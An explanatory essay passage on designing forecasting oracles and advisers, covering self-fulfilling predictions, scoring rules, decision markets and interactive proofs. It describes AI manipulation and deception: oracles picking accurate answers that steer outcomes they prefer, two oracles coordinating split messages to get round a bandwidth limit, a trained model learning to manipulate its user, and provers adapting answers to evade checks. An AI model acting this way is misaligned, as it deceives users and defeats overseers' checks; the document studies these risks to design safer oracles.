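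In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and a confident answer brings in money and effort while a bleak one drives them away. The answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, but 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announces slightly less than 0.8, the true probability is lower still, and repeated corrections lead down to 0.1. If it announces slightly more, they lead up to 0.9.

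So an oracle could tell the founder that her company has a 10% or a 90% chance of surviving, and either answer would be right. The evidence about her business supports both answers, and both have the same expected Brier score, so the choice between them must rest on some other basis. That basis also determines whether the company will probably survive, even though the founder didn't mention it in her question.

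Heitzig thinks this choice is more dangerous than the influence itself. People consult oracles to be influenced by the answers, but a capable system that can choose among answers could learn to pick those that lead to outcomes it prefers, such as worlds that are easy to predict. Requiring self-consistency wouldn't expose this, because every answer would be accurate.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig proposes removing the choice by reporting a set of probabilities instead of one. This requires extending the reaction function to sets. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event after people read the set $C$, and let $f(\emptyset)$ be its probability if the oracle gives no answer.

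An obvious requirement is that $f(C)$ should lie in $C$, so that the report is true once people have read it. This requirement is too weak to single out an answer. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it. In the startup example, $\{0.1\}$ and $\{0.9\}$ both meet it and have no element in common, so no set that meets it is contained in all the others.

The requirement also ignores what readers do with a range. Someone who reads "between 0.3 and 0.4" might settle on 0.35 and act on that. Heitzig therefore considers every subset $C'$ that a reader could adopt, and defines an operator that collects the resulting probabilities:

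$$F(C) = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

A set $C$ is strongly self-consistent if $F(C) = C$. Every way of narrowing the report then leads to a probability in the report, and every probability in the report would result from some way of narrowing it.

Enlarging $C$ gives readers more subsets to adopt and takes none away, so $F(C)$ can only grow. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, $F$ therefore has a smallest fixed point, contained in all the others. The oracle reports this set, which can't be empty because it has to contain $f(\emptyset)$. If answers have no effect on the event, as with rain, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

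The smallest fixed point can be an awkward scatter of values, so Heitzig also gives a version that allows only intervals and fills in any gaps. To compute it in the petrol example, we start from no answer and add reactions:

1. With no answer, the probability is 0.3, so the interval starts as the single point 0.3.
2. People who read 0.3 make the probability 0.35, so the interval grows to [0.3, 0.35].
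3. People who settle on 0.35 make it 0.375, so the interval grows to [0.3, 0.375].
4. The upper end continues through 0.3875 and approaches 0.4, where it stops.

The answer is [0.3, 0.4]. Heitzig proves that the result has this simple form under two conditions. The reaction to single numbers must be continuous and must never fall as the forecast rises. And a range must never provoke a reaction outside those that the single numbers in it would provoke. If $a = f(\emptyset)$, and $p^*$ is the limit of the sequence $a, f(a), f(f(a)), \dots$, then the oracle reports

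$$\big[\min(a, p^*),\ \max(a, p^*)\big].$$

The range runs from the counterfactual answer to the self-consistent one that a reader would reach by repeatedly correcting it.

| Answer to the petrol question | Probability once people read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (counterfactual) | 0.35 | Describes a weekend on which nobody read it |
| 0.4 (self-consistent) | 0.4 | Other questions may have several such answers |
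| 0.3 to 0.4 (set-valued) | Between 0.35 and 0.4 | Other questions may have very wide ranges |

The table also shows a small flaw in the set-valued answer, which is never false but is wider than a reader needs. Acting on any number in the range leads to a probability of at least 0.35. The range extends lower because the operator includes the reaction to no answer, and it contains the values just above 0.3 only because the interval version fills gaps.

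The theorem also doesn't cover warnings that people heed, because the probability then falls as the forecast rises. The method still works for these warnings, but the interval it gives can extend past the self-consistent answer. For example, if the reaction function is $0.6 - 0.5p$ and the unread probability is 0.3, the same steps give [0.3, 0.45], while the self-consistent answer is 0.4.

In the startup example, the range depends on where the sequence starts. Heitzig supposes that the company would succeed with probability 0.4 if the oracle gave no answer. This is below the precarious value of 0.8, so corrections lead down to 0.1. Under the conditions of the theorem, the oracle would then report [0.1, 0.4]. If the starting probability were 0.79, it would report [0.1, 0.79], and if it were 0.81, it would report [0.81, 0.9]. An error of 0.02 in estimating the starting probability could therefore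 change whether the founder reads that she will probably succeed or that she may well fail.

Reporting the range from the unread probability to the nearest stable answer would not fix this. If the unread probability were 0.6, the nearest stable answer would be 0.9, so the oracle would report [0.6, 0.9]. Investors who read that range and settled on 0.6 would lower the probability to about 0.54, outside the range.

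Heitzig's own calculation is even messier, because he assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the probability toward 0.4, which breaks the second condition. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest self-consistent set is then everything from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus isolated higher values such as 0.31 and 0.40. He also offers an "even-handed" variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the unread probability and all the self-consistent single answers, which here is [0.1, 0.9]. That treats the optimistic and pessimistic answers alike but tells the founder almost nothing. If she and her investors reacted to it as he assumes, the probability of success would be about 0.41.

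Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better. A rule that the designer fixes in advance stops the system from choosing the answer it prefers in each case, but the answer still has effects. The founder who reads [0.1, 0.4] will probably fail, although an equally accurate answer of 0.9 was available. By the definitions used here, the system is still an oracle as long as nobody picked the rule for these effects. If a rival investor had insisted on the pessimistic rule, the system would be a fixed device that serves someone's goal, like the prosecutor's investigation.

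The range is also hard to compute in practice, because it depends on how people would react to many reports the system never makes, and the system can learn only from the outcome of the report it does make. A self-consistent oracle has an easier task when repeated refitting converges, because each refit uses reactions to the forecast just published. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to unmade reports as an open question, and supports the proposal with proofs and calculated examples, not with a trained system.

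### Treating publication as an intervention

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate the question of what would happen after each answer from the decision about which answer to publish. A predictor handles the question, and a scaffold, the ordinary code around it, handles the decision. (The predictor belongs to a larger design for non-agentic AI, called Scientist AI.)

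Bengio and colleagues model the published answer as a variable separate from the predictor's estimate. The scaffold can query the probability of a shortage given $do(\text{answer} = 0.9)$, where *do* means that something outside the model sets the answer to 0.9. This differs from hearing that an oracle answered 0.9. A driver who hears that might infer that the oracle had data on a tanker strike, and would raise her estimate even if nobody else had heard the forecast. Setting the answer gives no evidence about strikes that have already begun. Bengio and colleagues require that it change only predictions about later events, so the query isolates the effect of publication.

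The query returns one number for each possible answer $q$. In the petrol example, it returns 0.35 for an answer of 0.3 and 0.4 for 0.4. These numbers make up the reaction function, and the predictor can estimate them without solving for a fixed point. No learning signal passes back through the published answer, so training doesn't reward the predictor for reactions that make its forecasts come true.

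The fixed point comes in when the scaffold decides what to publish. Ideally it releases a $q$ that satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ do(\text{answer} = q)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, $y$ is the event and $x$ is the context. This is the old condition of self-consistency, so there may be several solutions or none. If there are none, the scaffold can pick the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides. If even that gap is large, as it is for the bridge, it would be better to withhold the forecast, which the scaffold can also do.

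If there are several such answers, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Their examples include calibration on the fixed data, the size of the gap, and a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. The first two often don't help. In the startup example, the gap is zero for all three answers, and past calibration gives no reason to prefer any of them.

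The harm criterion does select an answer, and sometimes a good one. In the bank-run example, the self-consistent answers are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose depositors are already so nervous that the probability of a run is 70% if the oracle gives no answer. Heitzig's interval would be 70% to 90%, because corrections lead up to 90%. A scaffold that minimises harm would publish 10%, which would be accurate because it would calm the people who read it. Anyone with savings in the bank would probably prefer this to the neutral rule.

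In the startup case, somebody has to define harm. If harm means the company's collapse, the criterion favours 0.9. If it means the money investors lose when a startup fails, the criterion might favour 0.1, because fewer people would invest. Auditors can check that the scaffold followed its criterion, but the criterion still encodes a preference about the founder's future.

Such a scaffold selects answers for the outcomes they bring about, so by the definitions used here, the combined system is an agent whenever the harm criterion breaks a tie, even if the predictor inside it is not. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this, and say that their requirement keeps any agency at this stage explicit and audited instead of hidden in the predictor. Heitzig offers his construction as a replacement for the tie-break, but notes that it doesn't fit exactly, because their scaffold publishes one answer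 and his oracle reports a set. They disagree about whether a system is safer with no preference about outcomes or with one that people have written down. I think the bank run example supports the written preference, at least where nearly everyone agrees on what the harm is and the predictor estimates it reliably.

### Limiting the list of answers

A designer who can't remove the choice can limit its effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list of answers that people have checked in advance. In the most extreme version, it can say only "yes" or "no". People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards, so it is an agent in the sense used here. The list protects people because no message on it could persuade anyone to release the oracle.

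Even a single probability can carry a lot of information if the number of digits is unlimited, because the later digits could encode a message. Restricting the petrol forecast to multiples of ten percentage points would leave 11 possible answers, including the correct 40%.

The limit works only if the oracle doesn't spread a plan over several answers. To remove its reason to do so, Armstrong and O'Rourke want each reward to depend on a single answer. In their example, a question has 1,024 possible answers, so specifying one takes 10 bits, but the designers trust messages of only 5 bits. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. But unless the designers can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, the two might coordinate on a pair of messages that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

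Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling ones. Suppose the startup oracle can say only "succeed" or "fail", it earns a reward for being right, and people treat these words as forecasts of 100% and 0%. Under Heitzig's reaction function, the company succeeds with probability 0.95 after "succeed" and 0.05 after "fail". The oracle's one-bit answer therefore determines the company's chance of success. Either answer is right 95% of the time, so the expected reward is the same for both.

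Armstrong and O'Rourke propose choosing questions carefully. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would score best when the oracle gives no answer still scores best when it answers. A question about which of ten companies' shares will rise most next week might qualify if one company is far ahead and few traders act on the oracle's answers. The startup question doesn't qualify, because the company has a 40% chance of succeeding if the oracle gives no answer, which makes "fail" the better forecast, but once people act on the oracle's answers, "succeed" scores just as well.

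## What changes when the oracle is asked for advice instead of a forecast?

People who consult an oracle usually have a decision to make, and a forecast of a single event may not settle it. A baker choosing between site A and site B for a second shop could ask for four kinds of answer.

| Answer | Example | What the oracle needs to know about her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of an event | "The river will flood this winter with probability 5%" | Nothing |
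| Forecast for each option | "A shop succeeds with probability 60% at A and 10% at B" | Which outcomes she cares about |
| Ranking | "A, then B" | How she weighs those outcomes |
| Recommendation | "Open at A" | Enough to pick out the best option |

With either kind of forecast, the baker applies her own utility when she chooses, but the oracle needs a utility before it can rank the sites or recommend one. If a successful shop at B would earn ten times as much as one at A, B has the higher expected takings, and an oracle that ranked the sites by their chance of success would put them in the wrong order. If she doesn't say how much she cares about money, the oracle's answer depends on a guess or on its designer's view. A ranking still gives her more choice than a recommendation, since she can take the next site on the list if the landlord at A pulls out.

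Even a plain forecast involves somebody's utility once it is scored. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision about an event one can't influence has an equivalent proper scoring rule, which scores a reported belief by the utility that results from making the best decision for that belief. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives the converse, that every proper scoring rule matches the payoff in some decision. Suppose a walker loses 1 unit of utility if she gets soaked and 0.3 if she carries an umbrella, so she should carry it if the chance of rain is above 30%. A scoring rule equal to her payoff gives forecasts of 40% and 90% the same score, because she takes the umbrella either way. The Brier score corresponds to the payoff of a walker whose threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. The forecaster can answer honestly without knowing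 which decision the score corresponds to.

### The option nobody tries

Suppose a baker can open a shop at site A, where it would succeed with probability 0.6, or at site B, where it would succeed with probability 0.1. Success is worth the same at both sites. She asks an expert for both probabilities and opens wherever the forecast is higher. She then uses the Brier score to score only the forecast for that site, because nobody will find out how a shop at the other site would have done.

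If the expert is honest, she opens at A, and his expected loss is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If he falsely says 5% for A and honestly says 10% for B, she opens at B, and his expected loss is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. He therefore lowers his expected loss by steering her to the site where she has a 90% chance of failing.

The false forecast doesn't count against the expert, since it concerns a shop that never opens. People could at least discover from the weekends that the petrol forecast of 0 was wrong, but here the forecast for B is exactly right. If a hundred bakers followed such advice, about ten of their shops would succeed, and the expert's record would look perfect.

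An honest forecast of $q$ has an expected loss of $q(1-q)$, so the expert prefers the site whose probability of success is further from one half. With two sites, this preference conflicts with the baker's interest exactly when the two probabilities add up to less than 1. The expert therefore has no reason to lie when both sites will probably succeed, but always prefers the worse site when both will probably fail.

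Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that this problem affects more than the Brier score. If the user simply takes the option with the highest forecast chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule gives the expert the right incentives. A symmetric rule treats the outcomes alike, so it would give the same scores if "success" and "failure" swapped names. They also characterised the differentiable rules that do work and constructed one, which has to treat success and failure differently. (An expert who owns a building at B has a separate reason to lie. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with private stakes in a decision by adding a payment that offsets them, which requires the user to know roughly what they are.)

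### Decision markets and random choice

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed the decision market, a version with many experts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines it as one conditional prediction market for each option and a rule that turns the forecasts into a decision. Hanson suggested voiding the markets for the options that aren't chosen.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this goes wrong for a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. Each trader earns the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company picks wind, the solar market is void, and she earns nothing, even though her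 correction led to the better choice. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and she expects to earn 2/9.

Their remedy, which extends conference papers from 2011, is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every option some chance. If she takes option $a$ with probability $R(a)$, the expert's score is

$$\frac{1}{R(a)}\, S(p_a, y),$$

where $S$ is an ordinary proper scoring rule, $p_a$ is the forecast for that option and $y$ is the outcome. Rare choices count for more, and in expectation the two effects cancel. Suppose the baker opens at the site with the higher forecast 95% of the time and at the other 5% of the time. The honest expert's expected loss is

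$$0.95 \times \frac{0.24}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.09}{0.05} = 0.33,$$

as if she had opened both shops and scored both forecasts. Saying 5% for A now raises his loss to about 0.63, and changing which site she favours gains him nothing.

Chen and colleagues also show that a decision market can't give strict incentives for honesty unless every option has some chance of being chosen, because nobody has a reason to be accurate about an option that will never be tried. The same holds for a single expert, apart from rare exceptions. Traders don't have to know the probabilities in advance, but they must trust that none of them is zero.

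This honesty requires the baker to sometimes open at a site she believes is worse, which in the example lowers her chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. She could open at the worse site only once in a thousand decisions, which would barely lower her average chance of success, but the expert's score in that one case would then be a thousand times as large. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, a machine-learning system would also need huge amounts of training data when the probabilities are tiny.

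Her promise may not be believable either, because once she has the forecasts, she would rather just take the better site. Chen and colleagues concede that the commitment is "possibly noncredible". *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) finds a similar conflict when the user designs her own rule for acting on a scored report, since the rule that maximises her welfare removes the incentive to report honestly.

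The baker can avoid choosing at random by scoring forecasts of something she can observe whatever she decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking about observable proxies for the results of each option. The baker might ask how many people will walk past each site next month, count them at both, and open at the busier one. This works only as well as footfall predicts sales.

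### Paying for a recommendation

The baker could instead ask an adviser where to open, follow the recommendation, and pay her according to what happens. Chen and colleagues suggest offering the adviser a percentage of the profit, which lets the baker take the recommended option every time. They prove that a scoring rule can elicit the user's favourite option only if a convex function can represent the user's preferences over probability distributions of outcomes. Anyone who maximises expected utility meets this condition.

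*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that a user who maximises expected utility and rewards her adviser this way can learn only one thing besides the recommendation: the expected utility of the recommended option. If she also rewards accuracy about anything else, such as how widely the profits might vary, the adviser gains by recommending options that are easy to predict. In the paper's example, the best option leads to each of $m$ outcomes with equal probability, and another leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under the quadratic form of the Brier score, honest forecasts earn $1/m$ for the first option and 1 for the second, so the adviser recommends the second.

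Leaving aside degenerate cases and any private evidence the user may have, every scoring rule that avoids such bad incentives has the form

$$s(\mu, y) = f(\mu)\,(y - \mu) + F(\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected utility the adviser reports, $y$ is the utility the user actually gets, and $F$ is a convex function whose slope $f$ is never negative. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret $f(\mu)$ as a number of shares in the user's project. Each share pays one unit of money per unit of utility, and the adviser can buy more at rising prices.

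Suppose each share pays \$1 if the baker's shop succeeds and nothing if it fails. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An adviser who recommends A expects each share to be worth 60 cents, so he buys 60. They cost \$18.30 and he expects them to pay \$36, a profit of \$17.70. If he recommends B, he expects each share to be worth only 10 cents, so he buys ten, for an expected profit of 45 cents. He therefore recommends A, and the baker can infer from the number of shares he buys that he puts her chances at about 60%.

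The Brier score becomes a rule of this kind if the baker adds one point to the expert's score whenever the shop succeeds. The total is then $y - (p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest forecast of $q$ has an expected score of $q^2$, which is 0.36 at A and 0.01 at B. The extra point doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty about the chosen site is still best, but the expert now wants the shop to succeed.

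The formula allows $f$ to be zero, so the adviser doesn't have to share in the baker's success. A flat fee gives him no reason to lie or to find the best option. But if the baker wants him to gain by recommending the best site, his pay for any given report must rise linearly with her utility. He also can't have a negative share, which would let him profit from her failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this to groups of experts, with exceptions where some experts' information is already definitive. In general, nobody in the group may sell the project short. Members also can't earn money in proportion to how far they each change the user's mind, as traders in a prediction market do.

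### Does a share make the adviser an agent?

By the definitions used here, the adviser is an agent whose goal is the user's utility as she measures it, because the payment selects recommendations based on the outcomes they bring about.

The causal test from earlier shows the difference. Suppose the baker is contrary and always opens at the site her adviser recommends against. An oracle asked "which site gives a shop the better chance?" would still say A, because A is the correct answer whatever she does with it. An adviser who owns shares would say B, so that she opens at A. With an obedient user, both would recommend A, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers.

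A recommendation can also be scored in a way that doesn't depend on whether the user follows it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores a recommended action by the value it would have had in the state that actually occurred. This works for the umbrella, because the walker's choice doesn't affect the weather and the scorer can calculate how she would have fared with or without an umbrella. It fails for the baker's shop, because nobody observes how a shop at A would do unless she opens one there.

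An adviser given the user's goal is only as good as the measurement of that goal. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that users often can't specify their utility, and that an outcome might change what they value or their ability to report it honestly. The baker could avoid writing down a utility function by rating her satisfaction after a year. The adviser would then gain from anything that raised the rating, including advice that made her easier to please. Williams and colleagues' model, trained on ratings of this kind, learned to leave out drawbacks.

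Dividing the work between two experts may be safer. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert may know the best action and another knows the probable outcomes of every action. If the first makes a recommendation, the user always follows it and pays him in proportion to her utility. The second then gets an ordinary Brier score for forecasting the results of the chosen action. He can't affect the choice, so he has no reason to favour a predictable option, and the user learns the full range of outcomes.

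### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's own proposal keeps the forecasts for each option and removes the stake by making two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero:

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, y).$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictors, $a$ is the option the user takes, and $s$ is a symmetric proper scoring rule. The user is "optimistic", meaning that she believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then picks the best option on that basis.

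With two predictors and the Brier score, the penalty $q(1-q)$ for unpredictable outcomes applies to both and cancels, so neither gains if the baker chooses the more predictable site. Suppose both say 5% for A, hoping to send her to B. Either could switch to an honest 60%, which she would believe. She would then open at A, and the honest predictor would expect to gain $(0.6-0.05)^2 \approx 0.30$ from the other. If one claimed 90% for B, she would open there, and an honest rival would expect to gain $(0.9-0.1)^2 = 0.64$. In every equilibrium she opens at A and both forecasts for A are correct. Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule can achieve this unless it is zero-sum, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

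The guarantee is much weaker for the option she doesn't take. Predictors have no incentive to misreport B's chances, but they also have little incentive to forecast them accurately. Under the Brier score, both could forecast 50% for B and neither could gain by exposing the other's error, because it would have to get B chosen by forecasting more than 60%, which is further from the truth than 50%. If she sometimes chooses at random among the options she finds acceptable, predictors again have a strict incentive to forecast those options accurately. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scheme, this never requires her to risk a terrible option.

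The proofs depend on the assumption that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose the second predictor mistakenly assigns B a 70% chance of success. Even if the first predictor honestly reports 60% for A and 10% for B, the optimistic baker still opens at B. Hudson also considers a rule that averages the forecasts. This would correct the error if both predictors were honest, since A would average 60% and B 40%. But the first predictor can now profit by reporting 10% for A. That lowers A's average to 35%, so the baker opens at B, and the first predictor expects to win $(0.7-0.1)^2 = 0.36$ from its rival. A predictor that knows more than its competitor has an incentive to get the user to choose whatever its competitor is most wrong about.

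Hudson partly addressed this with experiments in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The user had random preferences and favoured actions with good forecasts, and training let the predictor learn how its forecasts affected her choice. With ordinary scoring, the predictor became very accurate about the actions she took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her utility levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring between two competing forecasts, accuracy and utility both kept rising, even when the forecasts differed because training had randomly switched off parts of the network.

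In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum training with two differing forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. This is encouraging, but both forecasts came from one model with random noise added, so neither competitor had the kind of lasting private knowledge that causes the problem in the example above.

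### Leaving the choice to the user

The baker can avoid most of these payment schemes by using a predictor that learned from past records and is not scored on the forecasts it gives her. It forecasts each option, and she, or a few lines of ordinary code, picks the best according to her own utility. Nothing in its training rewards it for sending her to B. Its forecasts can still be wrong because the records cover only shops that people actually opened. If only experienced bakers opened at sites like B, their results will make B look better than it would be for her.

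This division of labour also assumes that she can list her options. A plan for the shop with 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to serve coffee or open on Sundays, has 1,048,576 versions. At a minute each, she would need almost two years to read the forecasts. Chess has far more possibilities. The forum post *using betting markets to make decisions* contrasts about 3,500 publicly traded US stocks with some $10^{40}$ chess positions. It suggests running a new betting market at every turn on which move is most likely to win, and refunding the bets on moves that the player doesn't make.

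Grouping the options shortens the list but gives the forecasts more influence. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what to order. A prediction that the professor won't enjoy the meal could lead the professor to order something cheap, which would make the prediction come true. Hudson shows that competing predictors can handle a long list by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, which would take the baker 20 comparisons. The proof relies on the same assumption of shared knowledge, and even the first comparison is a strange question, because how well the baker would do with "some plan that includes coffee" depends on which of half a million plans she would then choose.

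In practice, the baker would probably ask another system to suggest ten good plans and request forecasts only for those. Hudson warns that if such a system is trained on forecasts of how its suggestions would turn out, and those forecasts favour predictable outcomes, the system will learn to suggest actions that are easy to predict. Even if the forecasts are honest, the system will have ruled out more than a million other plans before she chooses.

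## What changes when the answerer can adapt to the questions?

A baker who doubts an expert's forecasts can ask him more questions and check whether his answers are consistent. How much she learns depends on whether he can adapt each answer to her earlier questions. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, models both cases. An "oracle" in this field is a fixed function, with every answer settled before the first question. A "prover" chooses its answers as the questions arrive, and its goal is to get the questioner to accept a claim.

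### Turing's oracle

Turing introduced the oracle in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He supposed that we had some unspecified way to solve a certain class of mathematical problems, which includes the Riemann hypothesis. He called it "a kind of oracle as it were" and said nothing about its nature except that it "cannot be a machine".

Turing's o-machine follows a table of instructions like any other Turing machine, but it has a special state called *o*. When the machine enters this state, the symbols it has marked on its tape spell out a question. It then moves to one state if the true answer is yes and to another if it is no, and goes back to following the table. Turing proved that no o-machine can determine, for every o-machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever.

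Turing's oracle is always right. Later theorists kept the oracle as a fixed function from questions to answers but dropped the guarantee that the answers are true, so the machine querying it has to determine whether to accept them.

### Provers and verifiers

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined a proof as a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins but must run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. After they exchange messages, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

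In an interactive proof, an honest prover must almost always be able to get the verifier to accept a true claim (completeness), and no prover, whatever its strategy, may have more than a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted (soundness). Soundness lets the verifier rely on its own coin tosses without trusting the prover.

If $q_i$ is the $i$-th question and $a_i$ the answer, the difference between an oracle $O$ and a prover $P$ is

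$$a_i = O(q_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_i = P(q_1, \dots, q_i).$$

### Colouring four towns

Suppose four towns have a road between every pair, making six roads. A map-maker claims to have coloured each town red, green or blue so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. This is impossible, because with three colours at least two of the four towns must share one, and a road joins them.

An inspector tests the claim by picking a road at random and asking for the colours of the two towns on it. If the map-maker answers from a fixed colouring, at least one of the six roads joins two towns of the same colour, so each check catches him with probability at least 1/6. His chance of surviving 25 checks is at most $(5/6)^{25}$, or about 1%. But if the map-maker hears both towns before he answers, he can pass every check by saying "red and green". Asking about one town at a time doesn't help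 if he remembers what he said about the other.

With four towns, the inspector could ask for the whole colouring and read it. Random checks become useful when the full record is too long to read.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found a way to hold an adaptive prover to one colouring. In each round, the map-maker locks each town's colour in a separate box and hands over the boxes before the inspector names a road. The map-maker then gives her the keys to the boxes for the two towns that road joins. A map with $m$ roads takes $m^2$ rounds, which is 36 here, and a false claim survives them all with probability at most 0.14%. An honest map-maker with a colourable map can swap the colours around at random before each round, so the inspector sees only two different random colours and learns nothing about the colouring except that it exists. In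 the digital version, encryption replaces the boxes.

### Catching a single adaptive prover

A verifier can also constrain an adaptive prover by asking questions the prover can't predict. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe a method for checking sums, based on earlier work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Suppose the prover is asked for the sum of $h(x, y) = 2x + xy$ over every case where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The true sum is $0 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 5$, but the prover claims it is 6.

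1. The verifier asks for $h(x,0) + h(x,1)$ as a formula in $x$. The truth is $5x$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. To support its claim, the prover has to send something false, such as $6x$.
2. The verifier picks a random $x$ from 0 to 99, say 10. The prover must now defend the claim that $h(10,0) + h(10,1) = 60$, when the true value is 50.
3. The verifier asks for $h(10, y)$ as a formula in $y$. The truth is $20 + 10y$, which again gives the wrong total, so the prover sends something like $25 + 10y$.
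4. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 7, and works out for itself that $h(10,7) = 90$. The prover's formula gives 95, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover learns each random number only after sending the formula that the number will test. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each lie has at most a 1% chance of turning into a true statement. The prover therefore has at most a 2% chance of going undetected. With 100 variables, the sum would have $2^{100}$ terms, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds and a larger range of random numbers.

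Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, extended this technique to show that the claims a single prover can prove interactively (the class IP) are exactly the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (the class PSPACE). According to *Lecture Notes 22*, the summation result dates from 13 December 1989 and Shamir's from 26 December.

### Isolated provers

If the inspector has two map-makers, she can put them in separate rooms. Babai and colleagues' method is to put all the questions to one prover, then repeat one of them, chosen at random, to the other. Here, the inspector asks the first map-maker for the colours of the towns at both ends of a road, and the second for the colour of only one of them. The second doesn't know which road she picked, so his possible answers in that round form a fixed colouring, in which at least one road joins two towns of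 the same colour. If she picks that road, the first map-maker must either give both towns the same colour or disagree with his partner about at least one of them. She picks such a road with probability at least 1/6 and then repeats the revealing question with probability at least 1/2, so she catches them in each round with probability at least 1/12. After 53 rounds, their chance of avoiding detection is below 1%. This holds even if they confer between rounds, provided they can't do so during one.

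Alikhani et al. (2021), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, used distance to prevent two provers from communicating in an experiment on colouring. Since no signal travels faster than light, a prover that has to reply quickly enough can't receive information about the other's question before answering. The experiment worked at separations of 60 and 400 metres and took about one second.

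In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved that isolated provers and a fixed but untrusted oracle can prove exactly the same claims. To replace the provers with an oracle, we write down in advance what each prover would say after every possible series of messages. To replace the oracle with provers, we put the questions meant for the oracle to several provers separately and compare their answers, as police do with suspects.

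Babai and colleagues then proved that this class, called MIP, equals NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. If it is, a verifier can check more claims when the answerer has less freedom.

A computer can find a single prover's best strategy by searching the possible conversations one branch at a time and reusing its memory, like a chess program. This works because the prover's reply in one branch doesn't restrict its reply in another. It doesn't work for an oracle, which must give the same answer to the same question in every branch. Fortnow and colleagues instead guess the entire table of answers and then check it. If the questions can have up to 20 bits, the table has 2,097,151 entries, and every extra bit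 roughly doubles it.

When answers are fixed, a liar can no longer adjust one lie to fit another, but an honest answerer loses nothing, because the truth doesn't depend on the order of the questions.

### Cross-checking an AI system

An answering system is stateless if its answer depends only on the current question. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor in their Scientist AI to have this property. A language model with fixed weights comes close if each question starts a new conversation and the surrounding software doesn't carry over any memory. Within one conversation, its answers can also depend on earlier questions and its own earlier answers.

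Suppose the baker asks in separate conversations about site A. The model gives her shop a 60% chance of success, the river a 5% chance of flooding, and the shop a 10% chance of success if it floods and 80% if it doesn't. These answers conflict, because the last three imply an overall chance of

$$0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 76.5\%.$$

If she had asked all four questions in one conversation, the model could have made the numbers agree, so she would have learned less from their consistency.

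Statelessness doesn't help if what she will compare is clear from the question. The whole prompt counts as the question, so a stateless model that receives both towns in one prompt can still output "red and green" every time, because its table then has an entry for each road instead of each town.

Programmers can use the same idea to test software. Fortnow and colleagues describe Blum and Kannan's "instance checker", which tests a program's answer to one question by asking it others. If the program answers every question correctly, the checker almost always approves it. If the answer being tested is wrong, the checker almost always reports a fault, even if someone wrote the program to deceive it. The checker relies on the program being a fixed function, and only some problems have instance checkers.

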